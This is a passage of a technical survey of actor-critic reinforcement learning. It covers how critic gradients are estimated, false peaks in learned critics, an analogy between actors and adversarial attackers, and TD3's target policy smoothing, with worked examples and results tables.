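The first two terms form a target for the slope, just as $r$ plus the discounted next value forms a target for the value. For the pendulum, extra torque costs a little reward now and alters the angle and speed from which the pendulum continues. The slope target also bootstraps, since it depends on how the critic's own value changes across next states. (A gradient-norm penalty differs from this loss because it pushes the slope towards zero and not towards a target.)

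The slope term failed when D'Oro and Jaśkowski used it alone on the pendulum, even though it should be enough in theory because the bound contains nothing else. They used the exact physics in place of the learned model, so model error couldn't be the reason. The critic's slope quickly fell to nearly zero at all states and actions, which left the actor with nothing to follow. They don't know why. To fix this, they required the ordinary error to stay below a limit, and approximated this constraint with the penalty $\lambda|\delta|$, using $\lambda = 0.2$ in the main experiments. The slope term requires second derivatives, which roughly double the training time compared with the same model-based algorithm without it.

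### A separate network for the slope

Balduzzi and Ghifary avoid the dynamics model by using exploration noise as a measuring device. Their algorithm, GProp, has a third network, the deviator, which outputs an estimate $g$ of the slope at the actor's action. The program adds a small random vector $\varepsilon$ to the actor's action before applying it, and the critic and deviator together predict the result as

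$$Q_w(s,\pi(s)) + g \cdot \varepsilon.$$

The program compares this prediction with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the noise raises the torque by 0.1, the deviator's slope is 0, and the result is 0.06 better than predicted. The update raises the slope, and repeated trials like this one would bring it to 0.6, where the prediction is right. As the noise shrinks, the best linear fit of this kind converges to the true gradient. The actor follows $g$ alone, so the critic's own slope no longer matters.

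If the noise is too large, the value curves noticeably over the range where the deviator approximates it as linear. If the noise is very small, the deviator learns slowly, because the size of its updates is proportional to the noise. Balduzzi and Ghifary also proved a form of compatibility for GProp with rectifier networks, but for each unit of the actor separately. D'Oro and Jaśkowski argue, based on work outside reinforcement learning, that differentiating a value network and training the resulting gradient is more effective than training a separate network to output the gradient.

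### Slopes from values at nearby actions

Saglam and Kalogerias leave the critic's training alone and change only how the actor reads the critic. For each state, their algorithm draws a random vector $u$ from a standard normal distribution, moves the action by $\mu u$, and estimates the slope as

$$\frac{Q_w(s, a + \mu u) - Q_w(s,a)}{\mu}\;u.$$

With the rippled critic at $a = 0.5$, a step size $\mu$ of 0.1 and $u = 1$, the two values are 0.646 and 0.745, and the estimate is −0.99. Averaged over all $u$, the estimate is −1.00, because the ripple is much finer than the perturbations and cancels out.

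The method works less well on the bump from the earlier example. At 0.5, the critic's exact slope is about +1.7 and the averaged estimate is about +0.2. The estimate is closer to the true slope of −1, but it would still move the actor towards the bump. Comparing values can't remove the bump because it is an error in the values themselves, over a range comparable to the size of the perturbations.

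Saglam and Kalogerias proved a bound in which the critic's value error does appear. If the true slope changes by at most $K$ per unit of action, the error in the policy gradient is at most

$$\frac{L\sqrt{p}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\varepsilon_\mu}{\mu} + K\mu\right],$$

where $p$ is the number of action components and $\varepsilon_\mu$ is the root-mean-square error of the critic's values at the perturbed actions. Small perturbations magnify the critic's errors, and large ones blur the true value. With $\varepsilon_\mu = 0.01$ and $K = 2$, as in the ripple example, the best $\mu$ is about 0.07 and the bracket is about 0.28, compared with a possible slope error of 2 from differentiating the critic. Saglam and Kalogerias describe the gradient error as controllable at will, but that requires a critic whose value error shrinks faster than $\mu$.

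### Direct measurements of slope accuracy

D'Oro and Jaśkowski measured slope errors on the pendulum. They froze a randomly initialized actor and trained only the critic, using either MAGE's loss or the ordinary one. Both critics were trained with exact, differentiable physics, which also let the researchers compute true slopes by differentiating the return through the simulation. Every ten steps, they collected ten trajectories and averaged the absolute slope error across them. Over four runs, the error of MAGE's critic gradually fell, while the ordinary critic failed completely to predict the slope.

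This probably exaggerates how bad the slopes of an ordinary DDPG critic are. According to MAGE's pseudocode, both losses train the critic only at the current actor's action, not at the varied actions in the replay buffer. With a frozen actor, that means one action per state, so the ordinary critic had almost no data on how value changes with the action. DDPG's critic also learns from noisy actions and from the actions of older policies.

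Balduzzi and Ghifary built a task with a known true slope from two datasets of robot-arm movements, SARCOS (44,484 training examples) and Barrett (12,000). Each state consists of the positions, velocities and accelerations of seven joints, and the correct action is the set of seven joint torques. The reward is minus the squared distance from the chosen torques to the correct ones. The program is given only this reward and has to estimate the slope, which gives the direction toward the correct torques. In ten runs, the mean squared error of GProp's slopes fell below 0.005 on both datasets. The error of the comparison algorithm, which had a compatible critic of the kind Silver and colleagues used for the octopus arm, fell only to 0.03 on SARCOS and 0.07 on Barrett.

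GProp also learned better policies in those runs. Its test errors were 0.013 and 0.014, not far from the 0.006 and 0.005 of the same actor network trained directly on the correct torques. Of these experiments, this one most closely links better slopes to better behaviour, but its task is unusually easy for a critic because every episode lasts one step, so the critic never has to bootstrap. The comparison also doesn't include a critic like DDPG's, so it can't show whether a separate slope network beats differentiating an ordinary critic.

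### Did better slopes cause the better returns?

The cleanest comparison of returns is between MAGE and its main baseline, Dyna-TD3, which has the same dynamics model and number of updates and lacks only the slope term. D'Oro and Jaśkowski ran both on simulated control tasks, five times each, along with two versions of TD3 that used no model. In the first 100,000 steps, MAGE learned at least as fast as every baseline on every task. In longer runs on HalfCheetah, MAGE reached a maximum average return of 9,661 after 3 million steps, and Dyna-TD3 reached 8,373. Ordinary TD3 needed 10 million steps to reach 9,637. The spread between MAGE's runs was about 2,800, so its long-run advantage over Dyna-TD3 is uncertain.

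Since the actor learns only from the critic's slopes, a change in the critic's loss can affect the returns only by changing those slopes. It is unclear whether the change made them more accurate in those runs, because D'Oro and Jaśkowski tested accuracy only on the pendulum with a frozen actor. The slopes might instead have been steadier from one update to the next, for example. D'Oro and Jaśkowski were surprised that ordinary critics can train reasonably good policies with such inaccurate slopes. Part of the reason may be that slope errors at different states cancel.

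Saglam and Kalogerias compared their method with TD3 and SAC on six tasks, with ten random seeds each. In statistical tests, their method performed better on three tasks and was comparable to the others on the remaining three.

| Task | TD3 | SAC | Slopes from nearby values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,225 | 3,946 | 5,285 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,745 | 6,074 | 7,957 |
| Hopper | 3,620 | 3,585 | 3,688 |
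| Humanoid | 5,290 | 5,568 | 5,348 |
| Swimmer | 60 | 58 | 123 |
| Walker2d | 4,842 | 4,725 | 4,954 |

The paper attributes the gains to how the method computes the policy gradient and describes this as the only difference from TD3. But its list of settings shows another difference, because the actor's learning rate is 0.00005, compared with 0.0003 in TD3. A slower actor gives the critic more time to correct its errors, which could raise returns even if the policy gradient were computed the same way. The paper suggests that its gradients may be more accurate but does not measure their accuracy.

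The test of different perturbation sizes is also hard to interpret. Returns fell as $\mu$ dropped below 0.1, which fits the term $\varepsilon_\mu/\mu$ in the bound. But the algorithm uses the same $\mu$ for its exploration noise, so lowering it also reduces exploration. A run of TD3 with the lower actor learning rate, and a run that varies $\mu$ only in the slope estimate, would separate these explanations with little extra work.

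### A reward in one narrow interval

For some tasks, even a perfect slope gives the actor no useful direction. In *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, Na and Lee (2026) constructed a problem with one state and an action between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action is within a small distance of 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere. They trained DDPG on this problem and plotted the critic's value and the size of its slope at every action. The values varied irregularly across the range, which made the slopes noisy.

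The true action value here is flat, apart from a raised step around 0.5. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the two edges of the step, where it is undefined. The deterministic policy gradient theorem requires a differentiable value, so neither the theorem nor the bound of D'Oro and Jaśkowski applies. An actor that started at 0 and followed the true slope would never move. A critic shaped like a broad hill centred on 0.5 would have the wrong slope almost everywhere, but it would still lead the actor to the reward.

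Na and Lee's algorithm, Soft DDPG, produces a critic somewhat like this hill. It computes the actor's update from the critic's values at randomly perturbed actions and trains the critic on a smoothed Bellman equation. They compared it with DDPG on seven simulated tasks, with five seeds each. When they replaced the usual rewards with ones that change in jumps, Soft DDPG scored higher on six of the seven tasks. With the original continuous rewards, DDPG scored higher on five, including HalfCheetah, where DDPG scored 4,276 and Soft DDPG scored 189.

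They attribute the losses to the bias that smoothing adds when the value is already smooth. Noise may be another cause. Soft DDPG's actor update multiplies each perturbation by the critic's full value at the perturbed action, whereas Saglam and Kalogerias first subtract the value at the unperturbed action. The subtraction doesn't change the estimate's average, but they found that it often makes the estimate much more stable. If the critic's values are around 300, each component of a state's slope estimate has random noise of about 210 with Soft DDPG's perturbation scale of 0.2 and 50 samples per state.

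## False peaks in the critic and the comparison with adversarial examples

A false peak is a local maximum in the critic's value over actions where the true action value has no local maximum, such as the bump at 0.594 in the one-state example. A maximum at the edge of the allowed action range also counts. For example, if the critic's value keeps rising towards full torque while the true value falls, the critic has a false peak at full torque.

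The bump's shape does not show that it is false. If the true value were $1-a^2$ plus the same bump, the critic would be exactly right, and 0.594 would be the best action. Tasks that demand precision have real peaks as narrow as this. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot inserting a peg, where only a small region of actions has a high value.

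A peak can also be real but not the highest. If the true value had a bump of height 0.3 and the critic matched it exactly, there would be a real local optimum near 0.59, with a value of about 0.95. An actor stuck there would lose about 0.05 even though the critic had no error. Jain and colleagues study tasks of this kind, such as a simulated pendulum for which some ranges of action are unsafe. A better search for the critic's maximum, which their algorithm SAVO is designed to provide, helps in these tasks, but it can make the policy worse when the peak is false.

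### Where false peaks come from

A program that controls a pendulum almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so the replay buffer usually holds only one action for any given state. The critic has to estimate the values of other actions from similar states. If the buffer has no example of a certain torque in any similar state, the critic's loss does not correct the estimate for that torque.

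In *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Park and colleagues (2026) isolated this cause in a one-state problem with known true values. The best action, near −0.5, is worth about 26, and a lower, broader peak at 0.5 is worth 10. In the dataset, 80% of the actions cluster around 0.5 and 20% around −0.3. They fitted each critic directly to noisy rewards, without bootstrapping. The Flow Q-Learning critic, which has no penalty for unfamiliar actions, still overrated actions outside the data. The actor chose those actions when its penalty for straying from the data was weak, and mostly copied the inferior actions in the dataset when the penalty was strong.

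Their formula for the true value gives an idea of how large such errors can get. At an action of −0.3, the true value is 17.9 and rises at a rate of 67 per unit as the action decreases. A straight line with that slope reaches about 65 at −1, the edge of the range, where the true value is only 1.2. Critics built from rectifiers extrapolate in straight lines past their last bend, though not necessarily with this slope. The resulting false peak would be a long ramp up to the edge of the range rather than a narrow bump.

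Bootstrapping can put a false peak at an action that the data cover well. Suppose one torque leads to a state where the critic overrates the actor's next action by 5, while slightly different torques lead to states where the critic is accurate. The training target for the first torque is then nearly 5 too high, while its neighbours' targets are correct. A critic that fits these targets perfectly has a false peak at the first torque. More data on that torque won't remove the peak while the critic still overrates the next action.

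### Testing a peak by acting on it

To test directly whether the true value also falls on both sides of the peak, one can restore the same simulator state repeatedly and compare rollouts of the current policy that begin with the action at the peak or with actions on either side. The physics in the usual simulated walking tasks is deterministic, so with a deterministic actor one long rollout per action is enough. Randomness increases the number of rollouts needed. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 and two actions differ by 1 in expected return, each action needs about 800 rollouts before the difference is twice its standard error.

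In *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, Singh (2026) gave several critics the same 64 candidate actions. Singh executed each critic's highest-scoring action from a restored simulator state, then followed the same policy in every case. In a simple maze, the action chosen by a critic trained with temporal differences gave an average discounted return only 0.012 higher than a random candidate. In two harder mazes, with simulated four-legged and humanoid robots, no critic's choice was distinguishable from a random one. A single action often changes the return very little, so a false peak can be hard to detect even by executing the actions and comparing their returns.

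*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) describes replaying a simulated fire from the same moment with each of the 20 available actions. The researchers examined 64 cases (eight agents at eight moments) for each of four critics. In 19 to 47 of these cases, depending on the critic, every action led to the same return in every sampled replay, yet the critic still assigned credit that favored some actions over others. Where the actions did seem to matter, the replays did not establish their true order. For one critic, even 256 replays per action did not reach the precision the researchers had set in advance.

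A plot of the critic can't replace such a test, because it shows the critic's peaks but not which of them are real. It also covers only one state and usually one or two components of the action, so for a seven-joint arm it can miss most of the peaks. Jain and colleagues plot critics with several peaks and attribute the peaks to the tasks. That is reasonable where some actions are known to be unsafe, but the plots alone can't rule out that some of the peaks are false.

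Checking a peak against a second critic takes fewer resources but is not reliable. Fujimoto and colleagues note that TD3's two critics are not fully independent, since they learn from the same replay buffer and use each other's values in their targets. Both may therefore have the same false peak.

### How common and how sharp false peaks are

There is little direct evidence of false peaks in learned critics. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that deterministic policies can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic, and give this as a reason to smooth the critic's targets, but they don't show such a peak. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *SPAR* that critics trained offline can have sharp spurious peaks outside the data, but they don't measure them.

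They measured how far following the critic's gradient moves a policy from its data. On a dataset for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen, they compared two ways of correcting an imitation policy. One follows the critic's gradient, and the other samples candidate corrections and imitates those the critic scores highly. For each method, they computed a high percentile of the distance from its actions to the nearest actions in the dataset, scaled so that 1 is the edge of the data. This distance was 6.32 for the gradient method and 0.98 for the sampling method.

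The returns don't support treating this as strong evidence of false peaks. At the two non-zero weights that Zhao and colleagues tried for the critic's guidance, the two methods' task scores were within about two points of each other (74.1 against 76.2, and 64.2 against 65.3). If the critic's gradient did lead the policy to false peaks far from the data, they lowered its score only slightly. In another comparison, on Walker2d, an imitation policy's score fell from 109.7 to 0.0 after a simpler network learned corrections partly by following the critic's gradient. But Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the network averaging several distinct corrections into one bad one, which could happen even with a perfect critic.

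The clearest cases of false peaks come from problems simple enough for the true values to be known. In Na and Lee's one-state problem, only actions in a narrow interval around 0.5 earn a reward, so any peak elsewhere in DDPG's irregular critic was false. Singh used a point that moves in a plane, where the true value is the negative of the distance to the goal after the move. All the actions in the training data and the best action in every test lay inside a disk. Each critic then chose among 256 candidate actions, 71% of which lay outside the disk.

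| Critic | Choices outside the data | Average loss of true value |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference | 1% | 0.078 |
| Contrastive | 94% | 0.978 |
| Contrastive, bounded score | 60% | 0.644 |
| Random choice | 71% | 0.570 |

A contrastive critic learns to distinguish goals that the program later reached from unrelated goals. With perfect training, the unbounded version would rank the actions correctly, so its losses here come from errors in the learned function. With more candidates, the actions the contrastive critics chose had higher scores but lower true values. The temporal-difference critic learned from the same data and almost never chose an action outside the disk, so patchy data don't always produce a harmful false peak. However, the true value in this problem is a simple cone, and a critic for a walking robot has to learn a much harder function.

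None of these studies counts the false peaks in a critic trained on a standard walking task or measures their width. The experiment would take fairly little compute with deterministic physics and one rollout per action. The width matters for choosing a remedy, since averaging over nearby actions can flatten a narrow bump but does little to a ramp that spans half the action range.

### The actor as an attacker

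An adversarial example in image classification is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would see no relevant change. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) credits the discovery of such images with starting a field of attacks and defences. A common way to make one is to hold the classifier's weights fixed, compute the gradient of its error with respect to the pixels, and change each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error.

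Zhao and colleagues argue that following an offline critic's gradient amounts to generating adversarial examples for it. The comparison depends on three premises.

The first premise, a gradient with respect to the input, holds for DDPG and related algorithms. An attacker uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, and these algorithms use the critic's gradient with respect to the action.

The learned function also has to stay fixed while its input changes. This is true within a single actor update, which does not change the critic's weights, and throughout the actor's training in *SPAR*, which freezes its critics beforehand. In DDPG, however, the critic changes between actor updates.

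The last premise is that the score rises without a matching change in the truth. For images this is true by construction, because the alteration is too small to turn a cat into a dog. For an actor it depends on the critic. In the one-state example, moving from 0.5 to the false peak raises the critic's value and lowers the true value, which fits the comparison. Moving from 0.2 to 0 raises both by the same amount, so calling it an attack would be wrong. The gradient calculation is the same in both cases, so the comparison describes what can happen when the critic is wrong but isn't evidence that it is wrong.

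### Where the comparison fails

An attacker on images has to keep the change small. The actor in DDPG has no such limit and can move from one end of the action range to the other over many updates. It can therefore reach actions unlike any in the data, where the critic may be wrong over a wide region. (Offline methods that penalize distance from the data bring back something like the attacker's limit.)

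Small changes to actions are also less powerful than small changes to images. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) reports that adversarial perturbations were an order of magnitude more effective than random noise against trained policies. A linear function of $d$ inputs with slopes of equal size suggests why. Changing every input by a small amount in the best direction has about $\sqrt{d}$ times the effect of random changes of the same size. That factor is 84 for an image of 84 by 84 pixels and 2.6 for seven joint torques. Thousands of imperceptible changes can add up in an image, but a small change to seven torques raises the critic's value a lot only if the critic is steep there.

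Another difference is that an attacker can tailor a separate alteration to each image, whereas one actor network has to choose actions for every state. Suppose one parameter shifts the actor's output equally in 100 states, all with the action at 0.5. If the critic has the bump in only one of them, its slope is about +1.7 there and −1 in the other 99, so the average is −0.97 and the update moves the action down, away from the bump. If the bump is present in all 100 states, the average is +1.7 and the update moves the action up, toward the top of the bump. A real actor has many parameters and can respond differently to different states, so it may also learn to exploit an isolated error, but errors shared across states are easier to exploit.

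Trained critics may well have such shared errors. In the wildfire benchmark, each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with a median rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between agents. The replays were too noisy to show whether this common ranking was wrong.

The attackers in *Adversarial Policies* are closer to an actor than image attacks are. Each is a policy trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, and it can influence the opponent's observations only through its own behaviour in a shared environment. Like an actor, it is a single network that must act in many states, and it doesn't have to keep its changes small. But it learns from actual outcomes in the environment, so a higher score means it is beating its opponent more often, whereas an actor's score comes from the critic and can rise without any real improvement.

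### What happens when the actor's choice enters the data

In online training, the program executes the action that the critic overrates and adds the result to the replay buffer. This resembles adversarial training, a defence in which developers generate adversarial examples, label them correctly and train the classifier on them. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls the equivalent process in reinforcement learning corrective feedback. When a model predicts immediate rewards, as in a one-state problem, acting on its predictions produces data exactly where they are too high.

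Q-learning with bootstrapping does not necessarily benefit from executing the actions at false peaks and training on the results. Adversarial training uses correct labels, whereas a bootstrapped target can come almost entirely from the critic. If a false peak arises because the critic overrates the next state, executing the action produces another target with the same error.

Correction can also be slow. With a million transitions in the buffer and batches of 64, DDPG draws a given transition about once in 15,600 updates. The actor may spend thousands of steps at a false peak before the new data make up a noticeable share of each batch. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that this correction never happens in offline training, because the actor collects no new data.

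### Searching for the worst action

Research on robustness runs the same search in reverse. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, want policies that still work when something disturbs the motors. They train an extra critic, $Q_{\text{adv}}$, to estimate returns under the worst disturbance, and look for

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s, \pi(s)+\delta),$$

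the change of at most $\epsilon$ in each action component that lowers this critic's value the most. The method is projected gradient descent. The algorithm takes a step down the critic's slope, moves any component that has gone beyond the limit back to it, and repeats. The TD3 version then trains the actor on a weighted mix of its ordinary value and its value under this disturbance.

Unlike an ordinary actor, this search is limited to small perturbations. On the bumpy critic, the lowest value within 0.2 of the false peak is 0.37, while the lowest within 0.2 of the true optimum is 0.96. Ranking actions by the lowest value near them would therefore favour the true optimum over the false peak. It would also reject a real narrow peak, such as the right motion for inserting a peg.

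A search for low scores, like a search for high ones, can go wrong by exploiting the critic's errors, in this case by finding an action that the critic underrates. *Towards Robust Policy* (2024) discusses an attack that alters a policy's observations so that it picks the action with the lowest critic value, and warns that the attack can fail when the critic is poorly trained. The proposed fix is to run the victim policy in the test environment and train a better critic on the resulting data.

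## Smoothing the critic's targets over nearby actions

If a false peak in the critic's values covers only a small range of actions, averaging the values over a wider range flattens it. TD3 does this when it computes the critic's training targets, a technique Fujimoto and colleagues named target policy smoothing.

### How TD3 computes a target

TD3 processes each of the 100 transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ in a batch as follows.

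1. The target actor outputs an action for the next state, $\pi_{\theta'}(s')$.
2. The program draws a random number for each component of that action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. It cuts any number beyond 0.5 in either direction back to 0.5 or −0.5.
3. It adds the numbers to the action and moves any component that is now out of range back to the nearest limit. Otherwise the target could depend on an action that the motor can't produce.
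4. Both target critics score the noisy action, and the program keeps the lower value.
5. It multiplies that value by $\gamma$ and adds the reward. Both critics then take a gradient step towards the result.

Clipping the noise at 0.5 changes only about one draw in 80 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.198, so the calculations below mostly ignore it. *A Unified Dynamics Framework* still used the same limit for its underwater robot in 2026.

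Each target contains a single random draw, so the averaging happens during training. A squared loss is smallest when the critic outputs the mean of its targets, and the program draws new noise every time it reuses a transition. Leaving aside the second critic, the values are therefore consistent when

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s') + \varepsilon)\,\right].$$

This is the Bellman equation for a policy that adds the noise $\varepsilon$ to every action, so the critic learns the return from taking exactly $a$ now and following that slightly noisy policy afterwards. This policy is noisier than the one that collects the data, whose exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The final evaluation uses no noise.

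For example, suppose a single state repeats forever, the reward is $1 - a^2$ at every step, and the actor always outputs 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the noiseless policy has a value of 100. The noisy policy receives an average reward of 0.96 per step, so the critic's value for the action 0 is $1 + 99 \times 0.96 = 96.04$. The shortfall of 3.96 does no harm here because it is the same for every action. In a task with many states, it would vary between states and could mislead the actor.

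Fujimoto and colleagues regard some of this as a benefit. They compare the method to SARSA, an older algorithm whose targets use the next action actually taken, even if it was exploratory. SARSA tends to assign higher values to actions that still work when perturbed slightly.

### What averaging removes

For normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a sine wave keeps its shape but shrinks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sin(k(a+\varepsilon))\right] = e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}\,\sin(ka).$$

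With $\sigma = 0.2$, a wave with $k = 2$ keeps 92% of its height, and one with $k = 10$ keeps 14%. The fine ripple that stopped gradient ascent in the earlier example has $k = 200$ and practically vanishes. (About 1% of it survives the cut at 0.5, because the draws beyond the cut all land on exactly 0.5 or −0.5.)

A function that curves gently changes by about half the variance of the noise times its second derivative:

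$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(a+\varepsilon)\right] \approx f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 f''(a).$$

The true value in the running example, $1 - a^2$, has a second derivative of −2 everywhere, so averaging lowers it by 0.04. The changes add up across action components, so averaging over seven joints with this curvature would lower the value by 0.28.

The bump in that example has a height of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging spreads it to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.206$ without changing its area, so its height falls to $0.5 \times 0.05/0.206 \approx 0.12$. Ignoring the action limits, the averaged critic is

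$$0.96 - a^2 + 0.12\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-0.6)^2}{2 \times 0.206^2}\right).$$

The bump's steepest upward slope is now 0.36, at an action where the rest of the curve slopes down at 0.79, so the false peak is gone. The only remaining peak is at about 0.015, close to the true optimum. The false peak remains if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but disappears at about 0.12.

Averaging does little to reduce wide errors. On a straight ramp, the draws above and below the action cancel, so the average stays the same. At the edge of the range, half of the draws fall outside and the program moves them back to the edge. The average action is therefore only 0.08 away from the edge. The hypothetical ramp from the previous section reached 65 at an edge where the true value was 1.2. Averaging would lower that estimate to about 60.

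### The actor still climbs the unsmoothed critic

Suppose the bumpy critic's estimates apply to the next state, where the target actor chooses the action 0.594, at the top of the bump. Without noise, the target includes a value of 1.144 for an action whose true value is 0.647. Adding noise lowers the included value to 0.728 on average, which reduces the excess passed back to the previous state from 0.50 to 0.08.

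TD3's actor update contains no such noise. It follows the slope of the first critic at exactly $\pi_\theta(s)$, and that critic still has the whole bump. In that state, the slope at 0.5 is still +1.7, and the actor still climbs to 0.594. A task that lasts only one step has no next action, so target policy smoothing changes nothing.

Smoothing therefore helps with false peaks that bootstrapping creates from an error in a later state. If the later error is narrow, averaging reduces its effect on the target, which shrinks the peak one step earlier. Smoothing doesn't directly correct a false peak caused by missing data, because the program uses the noisy action only to compute the target and doesn't train the critic on that action.

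The usual explanation leaves this out. According to Spinning Up's *Twin Delayed DDPG*, part of OpenAI's teaching documentation, a DDPG policy will quickly exploit an incorrect sharp peak in the critic, and target policy smoothing prevents this by smoothing the critic over similar actions. This is inaccurate because the actor does not maximize the averaged values.

SAC, introduced by Haarnoja and colleagues, comes closer to that description because its actor learns from randomly sampled actions and so climbs an average over nearby actions. The width of that average depends on how random the policy is, and training can narrow it.

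### Learning a smoothed value function

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, trained the critic to represent the averaged values themselves. Their policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$, and their critic estimates

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q^\pi(s, a + \varepsilon)\,\right],$$

the expected return when the first action comes from a normal distribution centred on $a$. In their algorithm, Smoothie, the actor's mean climbs $\tilde{Q}$.

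Smoothie adds the noise to the recorded action rather than to the next action. Given a transition with action $\tilde{a}$, it draws a "phantom" action $a$ near $\tilde{a}$ and trains $\tilde{Q}(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\,\tilde{Q}(s', \mu(s'))$. The value at each action therefore averages the outcomes of nearby recorded actions. This average is weighted correctly only if the buffer's actions are spread evenly or the program reweights them. Nachum and colleagues found they could skip the reweighting in practice.

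They also proved that the derivative of $\tilde{Q}$ with respect to the variance of the noise is exactly half its second derivative with respect to the action. The approximation above for gently curved functions follows from this. Smoothie uses the result to learn the variance of the noise, increasing it where the critic curves upward and decreasing it where the critic curves downward.

One test compared DDPG and Smoothie on a problem with one state and two real peaks in the reward. Both algorithms started on the lower peak. DDPG explored widely enough for its critic to learn about the higher peak, but its actor followed the local slope and stayed near the lower one. Smoothie reached the higher peak. Its noise narrowed at first, widened as it crossed between the peaks, and shrank almost to nothing at the end.

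The same rule would narrow the noise at a false peak, so the protection would fade where it is needed. $\tilde{Q}$ is also a trained network with its own errors, and the actor follows its slope directly. Nachum and colleagues state that smoothing can remove local optima but never add them, which holds only for actions with a single component. With two or more, averaging can flatten a narrow ridge between a low hill and a high one, leaving the low hill as a separate peak.

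Smoothie matched or beat DDPG on every simulated control task, with six runs each, and doubled DDPG's return on Hopper. But Smoothie also learned its own exploration noise and penalized large policy changes, and the penalty alone made a significant difference on Hopper and Humanoid. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from smoothing.

### Building the smoothing into the Bellman equation

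Soft DDPG, the algorithm of Na and Lee, starts from a smoothed Bellman equation,

$$Q_\sigma(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q_\sigma(s', \pi(s') + \sigma w)\,\right],$$

where $w$ is standard normal noise. They contrast this with TD3's smoothing, which they call a heuristic. But apart from the second critic and the cut at 0.5, it is the same equation that TD3's targets imply. They point out that $Q_\sigma$ is not the ordinary value function averaged over nearby actions, and show that it is the action value of a Gaussian policy. The first action is exact, as in TD3.

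The larger change is in the actor's update, which estimates the gradient of the average of $Q_\sigma$ around the actor's action. For a fixed noise level this average is $\tilde{Q}$, so in principle the actors in Soft DDPG and Smoothie follow the gradient of the same function. Smoothie trains a network to represent that function, while Soft DDPG estimates it from samples of a critic that isn't smoothed in the current action.

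Na and Lee bound the bias that the noise introduces. If the reward changes by at most $L_R$ per unit of action and the distribution of next states by at most $L_P$, then

$$\left|Q^\pi(s,a) - Q_\sigma(s,a)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\sigma\sqrt{m}}{1-\gamma}\,\left(L_R + \gamma L_P V_{\max}\right)$$

at every state and action, where $m$ is the number of action components and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. In the repeating-state example, $L_R$ is 2 and $L_P$ is 0, so the bound is 39.6, ten times the actual bias of 3.96.

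The bound doesn't cover the experiments in the paper. With deterministic physics, even a tiny change in torque moves all the probability to a different next state, so no finite $L_P$ exists. Discontinuous rewards also have no finite $L_R$, and Na and Lee designed the method for those rewards.

The table gives the scores from their comparison with DDPG, on the usual rewards and on versions that change in jumps. Under the modified Hopper reward, for example, the agent gets 5 points for every half metre it moves forward.

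| Task | DDPG, usual reward | Soft DDPG, usual reward | DDPG, jumps | Soft DDPG, jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,704 | 3,742 | 191 | 272 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,276 | 189 | 1,599 | 1,698 |
| Hopper | 1,244 | 884 | 15 | 22 |
| Walker2d | 2,218 | 1,650 | 13 | 80 |
| Humanoid | 2,496 | 438 | 580 | 144 |
| Inverted pendulum | 893 | 858 | 10,275 | 10,383 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 280 | 9,343 | 14,679 | 19,284 |

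Of Soft DDPG's six wins on the modified rewards, those on Ant, Walker2d and the double pendulum are better evidence than the other three. On Hopper, 22 points correspond to little more than two metres, so neither algorithm learned to hop far. On the inverted pendulum, both scored near the maximum of 10,400. On HalfCheetah, the gap between them is smaller than the spread between seeds.

The win on the double pendulum with the usual reward is probably due in large part to a weak baseline. DDPG scored 280 there, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues tested two versions of DDPG that reached 8,370 and 9,356.

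Na and Lee chose the noise level by testing five values on Ant, the only walking task where Soft DDPG won with the usual reward. A standard deviation of 0.2 worked best, 0.5 was worse, and performance collapsed at 0.001. Negligible smoothing, which Na and Lee blame for the collapse, should give roughly DDPG's performance. A more likely cause is that the actor's slope estimate divides by the standard deviation, which makes its random error about 200 times larger at 0.001 than at 0.2. Because Soft DDPG also changes the actor's update, the results provide little evidence about the effect of smoothing the targets alone.

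### What happens without the smoothing

Fujimoto and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2018. They removed each of TD3's three components in turn (the second critic, the delayed actor updates and the smoothing). They also added each one alone to a retuned DDPG that had TD3's network design, learning settings and exploration noise. They ran ten trials of 1 million steps each for every version and averaged the scores over the last ten evaluations.

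| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with smoothing | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |

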